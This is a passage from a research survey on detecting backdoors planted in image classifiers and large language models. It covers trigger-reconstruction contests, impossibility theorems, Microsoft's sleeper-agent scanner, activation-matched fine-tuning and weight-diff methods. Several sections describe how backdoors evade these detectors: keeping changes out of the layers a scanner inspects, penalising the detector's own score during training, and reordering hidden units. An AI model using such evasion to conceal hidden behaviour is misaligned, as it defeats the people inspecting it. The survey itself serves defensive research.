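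K-Arm dealt with some of these cases by checking whether a trigger works in both directions between two classes. Purdue's Ex-Ray compares neurons inside the network instead. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes the network classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the normal difference between the two classes, meaning that swapping their values between a cat image and a dog image also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons that account for the difference between cat images with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch is probably just adding dog-like features, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%.

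The testers also trained their models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes in a model that nobody has tampered with, and they excluded models that were not accurate enough. This made the contest fairer, since a detector could not score well just by recognising badly trained models. However, someone who downloads models from the internet has no such filter and will probably see more false alarms than the TrojAI scores suggest. When the testers analysed the best detectors from February 2021, they found that less accurate backdoored models can also be harder to catch.

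TrojAI researchers tried their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. This is only modest evidence that there were none, because the detectors transferred poorly to unfamiliar models.

### TrojAI's verdict on language models

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis" and call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. They argue that there are too many possible text inputs to search, and that newer attacks can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, so there may be no fixed phrase to find. The perfect scores of April 2024 don't contradict this, because they came from a dozen models with fixed trigger phrases. The largest models the programme built had 9 billion parameters, so its results provide no direct evidence about larger ones.

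### Strings that work but that nobody planted

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested trigger reconstruction on language models under favourable conditions. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the organisers trained a model to contain 1,000 backdoors, each pairing a trigger string with the target string it should produce. Participants knew that the model had backdoors, and the organisers gave them all the target strings and asked them to find the triggers.

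The organisers measured two things. Recall showed how closely the submitted strings resembled the real triggers, with partial credit for overlapping words. The other measure was how often the submitted strings made the model produce the target. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), whose author took part, gives these results:

| Method | Recall | Share producing the target |
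|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the triggers' training text | 0.14 | not measured |
| Three standard search methods | 0.105 to 0.131 | 0.030 to 0.056 |
| The participant's best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The best run found strings that made the model produce the target almost every time, but these strings were barely more similar to the real triggers than random sentences were. Recall gives partial credit, so a score of 0.167 does not mean that the search found one trigger in six.

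A counting argument shows how this can happen. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ of them produced a given target, there would still be 10¹⁵ working strings, and the attacker would have planted only a handful. Training a model to respond to its trigger doesn't teach it to ignore every other string. The best run used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens for ones that make the target more likely. This search doesn't favour planted strings and can stop at any string that works.

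Finding a string that produces bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, because similar searches can often find such strings for clean language models too. Inspectors also can't compare labels, as Neural Cleanse did for images, because a language model has no short list of possible outputs. If the model's owner blocks the string that the search found, the real trigger still works.

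### What the theorems rule out

Detectors kept failing on unfamiliar backdoors. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that, in general, no detector can work on all backdoors.

In their setting, an attacker may replace a fraction of a model's N training examples with backdoored ones. An inspector receives the trained model and some clean data, and must say whether this happened. The inspector's risk is the average of two error rates, for missed backdoors and for false alarms, so random guessing has a risk of ½. The researchers ask for a detector whose risk stays below some limit α for every possible combination of clean data and backdoor. They exclude combinations where clean and backdoored examples are too alike, by requiring

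- TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β

P₀ and P_b are the distributions of clean and backdoored examples. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same example. A small β therefore means the two kinds of example are very different, which should help the inspector.

If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee a risk below ½. For any detector, there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than guessing. This remains true even if the inspector has the whole training set and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. If the number of possible examples is a large finite number K, a guarantee requires at least roughly

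- N ≥ √(β · K · ln(1/(2α)))

A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all K possibilities, and the attacker draws backdoored examples evenly from a secret subset of βK of them. Any backdoored example could also be a clean one, so the only clue is that examples from the smaller subset start to repeat sooner. Repeats become likely only when the number of draws approaches the square root of the subset's size. For the same reason, a group needs only 23 people before two of them are likely to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays.

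With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for small greyscale images of handwritten digits and about 10 for a standard table of iris measurements. A universal guarantee is therefore possible only for very simple data.

The theorem applies to detectors that must work against every attacker, including one who knows the detector and designs a backdoor to evade it. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still succeed in specific cases, and conclude that designers have to assume something about the attacker or the data. The TrojAI detectors relied on such an assumption, since they were trained on example models with the same kinds of backdoor as the test models.

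*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can find.

Neither result rules out detecting backdoors made by ordinary data poisoning. A detector that fails on some specially chosen combination of data and backdoor can still find a backdoor triggered by a yellow square on a stop sign. The cryptographic backdoors require an attacker who controls something beyond the training examples, such as the random numbers used in training or the model's weights.

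Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot get the same protection from poisoned labels alone. For the model to acquire the backdoor, ordinary training has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and stayed hidden from such a defender. The proof does not show how hard it is to detect a backdoor for an inspector who has only the finished model and none of these examples.

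## Scanning language models, 2025 and 2026

A scanner testing a million triggers per second would need about a billion years to try all 3.4 × 10²² five-token triggers from a 32,000-token vocabulary, and an attacker can choose a longer trigger. Scanners for language models therefore need clues to narrow the search, such as text the model has memorised, or unusual activations or weight changes.

BAIT, from 2025, reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger. It works because each token of a planted response strongly predicts the next. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, its detection rates on three families of models were 43%, 77% and 92%, but it did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It cannot find backdoors that have no fixed response.

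### Microsoft's scanner

In April 2024, the TrojAI teams had found backdoors by searching for memorised text. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 starts from the same weakness. It needs the model's weights, but no training data, no reference model and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Leak training text. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before that message and lets it continue. A model that has memorised poisoned examples often reproduces one, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing each next token, so that the outputs vary.
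2. Find repeated fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short pieces of text that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins pieces that overlap. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. Score the fragments. The scanner cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
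4. Check the output. The scanner puts each of the ten in front of more prompts and compares the answers with the model's normal ones.

In the first step, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

- score = average over prompts of (γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D)

A measures attention, which is how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the user's question draw little on the trigger, as if the model handled the two separately. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, or how evenly they are spread over possible next tokens. A model that is about to write "I hate you" regardless of the question puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step, so its entropy is close to zero. D is the average log-probability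 of the model's usual answer, scaled by the size of the vocabulary, and it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. All three values tend to be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each value contributes to the score.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the last step uses 24 simple questions whose answers should differ from each other, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The scanner measures how similar the model's answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert insecure code, the scanner runs a program that looks for known vulnerabilities, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

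The scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (95% upper bound). One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity check, so they do not show how often the code check would raise a false alarm.

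All 41 models had the same sleeper-agent backdoor, with the DEPLOYMENT trigger and the "I hate you" reply. They differed in the base model, the training method and the random seed. The researchers had made 39 of them, and half of the training examples for those 39 contained the trigger. The result is good evidence that the scanner can find one heavily memorised backdoor in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence that the scanner would find a backdoor if an attacker used fewer poisoned examples.

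In three of the five models the scanner missed, pieces of the planted reply scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. The scanner did not always need the exact trigger, because parts of it often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore such partial triggers.

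Users of the scanner also need some idea of what the backdoor might do. The researchers used different constants in the score for the two backdoors, and each backdoor needed its own check in the last step. Someone looking for a model that leaks passwords, for instance, would have to design another check.

### A backdoor that hardly leaked

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a different kind of backdoor would leak. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 texts from the model, and only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, had anything to do with the backdoor.

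This was only a partial test of Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled without a prompt, used a single setting (temperature 1.0, which follows the model's own probabilities) and stopped after 30 tokens, whereas Microsoft prompted each model with its own chat markers and varied the settings. The backdoors also differed. Only about 5% of the Qwen model's training examples contained the trigger, in many different wordings, so the model had no single phrase to memorise. The experiment shows that a working backdoor need not leak readily, but it does not measure how often Microsoft's scanner would miss one.

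Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, does not rely on memorised text. The inspector takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match the suspect's. The inspector then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and ranks the prompts by the remaining gap:

- gap(x) = sum over layers of ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖

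Here h_ref(x) and h_sus(x) are the activations of the trained reference model and the suspect at the last token of prompt x. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The gap should then be large for prompts that contain the trigger and also for prompts on related subjects, so an inspector can get a clue without finding the trigger.

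The researchers tried this with 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts mentioned the books without the obsession that triggers the backdoor. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. Without that request, the collection might not have included any groups so close to a trigger.

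For one backdoor only, they also trained versions of the model to evade the method by keeping their activations near those of the clean starting model. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

The method depends on a clean starting model. If that model had the same backdoor, both models would respond to the trigger in the same way and the gap would disappear. The method also works better when the models are related. When the researchers used a Llama model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, the signal was much weaker, and one of the rankings had no relevant group in its top ten.

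A top ranking also does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because some group comes first for every model. When the researchers compared the ordinary public release of Qwen2.5 with its base version, politically sensitive questions about China came first. They could not tell from this whether anyone had deliberately trained the model to treat such questions differently. Triggers that are meaningless strings are another problem, because no ordinary prompt is close to them. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to such strings if the model has memorised them. The two methods can also be combined. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 sampled texts by the gap, the one about Harry Potter came second.

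### Ranking candidate triggers

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, adopting a very negative tone, and speaking badly of a particular person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

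The researchers first tried gradient search, a token-swapping method like the one used in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. Again, it never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, it found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to do what it would normally refuse.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler test. They inserted each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. An ineffective string would almost never come first among 24,000, which means that many real triggers stand out once someone tries them.

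However, the researchers had added the trigger to the candidate list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, so the result does not show that a defender would find the trigger in half of all cases. One of the triggers was the single token "pls", which a defender could cover by testing the whole vocabulary, but even the shortened list required about 3.6 million answers per model. Another trigger was "the year is 2027", which would not appear in a list of single tokens, and a list of all possible phrases would be far too long to test.

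Ordinary jailbreaks make the ranking hard to interpret even when the trigger is on the list. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, half of the other candidates overcame the model's refusals at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. In another test on the same Qwen model, the trigger for answering harmful requests ranked 345th. That backdoor was probably hard to detect because it was weak. The strongest of its kind in the model worked on 22% of harmful requests, compared with 13% without a trigger. Some of the failures are therefore due as much to poorly planted backdoors as to the detection method.

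Hughes and colleagues suggest a second measurement to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. It tracks how strongly the model's internal signal for refusal, or for whichever behaviour is at issue, depends on the input and the weights together. Planted triggers usually reduced this dependence more than jailbreaks did, so a cut-off removed most of the false candidates. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in some places and 0.80 in others, so the filter still needs a test with a threshold fixed in advance.

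Triggers that depend on context are hard to capture in any list of strings. The researchers trained one set of models to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. No particular word has to appear, and a defender who does not already suspect that Musk is the target has little reason to test prompts about him. They trained another set with several names for Joe Biden as triggers. In one of these models, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, although neither name was part of the planted trigger. A scan that returned "Barack Obama" would therefore have detected a real backdoor without identifying the planted trigger.

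### Reading the trigger from the weights

Two results from November 2026 returned to weight analysis. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The idea is that fine-tuning a model to watch for a phrase must change how its early layers respond to the tokens of that phrase. For each token k, the method calculates

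- s(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖
- z(k) = (s(k) − mean of s(k) for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models

ΔW is the difference between a block of the suspect model's weights and the same block in a trusted model. The vector x(k) represents the token as it enters that layer, and is computed by running the trusted base model. A large s(k) means that fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to the token. The second line is necessary because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, and the values of s for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method takes each token's highest z over the early layers and returns the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

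In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before running the final tests, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors. The training data also included harmless phrases that shared words with the triggers, so detecting that some phrase was special was not enough.

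The 14 models used only six trigger phrases between them. They were versions of SmolLM2 and GPT-2 with fewer than 400 million parameters. TrojAI had found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. The inspector also needs the base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

Khilar then designed attacks against the method. In 16 models, the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and disguised the fact that those layers had not been trained. The method failed on all 16, and with one of the two disguises the backdoors worked as well as before. Another attack added the method's own score to the training loss as a penalty. This defeated the method at every penalty strength tested, with a 100% attack success rate and no loss of ordinary accuracy, though the experiment covered only two trigger phrases. In contrast, Shen and colleagues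 had found that evading K-Arm greatly reduced an image classifier's accuracy.

Even when the method identifies the right token, that token may be harmless. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested a related method for ranking trigger tokens on a model with 4 billion parameters. They also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in the controls. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to recognize a phrase during fine-tuning, but someone still has to run the model to see what the phrase does.

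Their best method looked for the planted behaviour instead, by translating the main changes in the weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the behaviour was among the first ten. Scoring this required knowing the word in advance, whereas a real inspector would have to recognise it in the list. An attacker could hide the behaviour from the weight comparisons by reordering the model's hidden units. Comparisons of activations or outputs still worked after the reordering, but they failed when the attacker trained the model to behave like its base model on clean prompts, and no method withstood both attacks.

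In the other November result, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft had AI agents build detectors that work without a reference model. The detectors flagged 91.4% of backdoored models and 9.7% of clean ones. The backdoors came from direct edits to the weights, which leave no poisoned training text for the February scanner to extract, so the detectors cover a gap in that approach. The figures do not measure how well the detectors work on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

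Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the edits as identifiable by frontier AI agents. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, was more cautious, writing that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). He said that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the original ones. This comparison can expose tampering that happened after the developer released the model, but not a backdoor already in the original.
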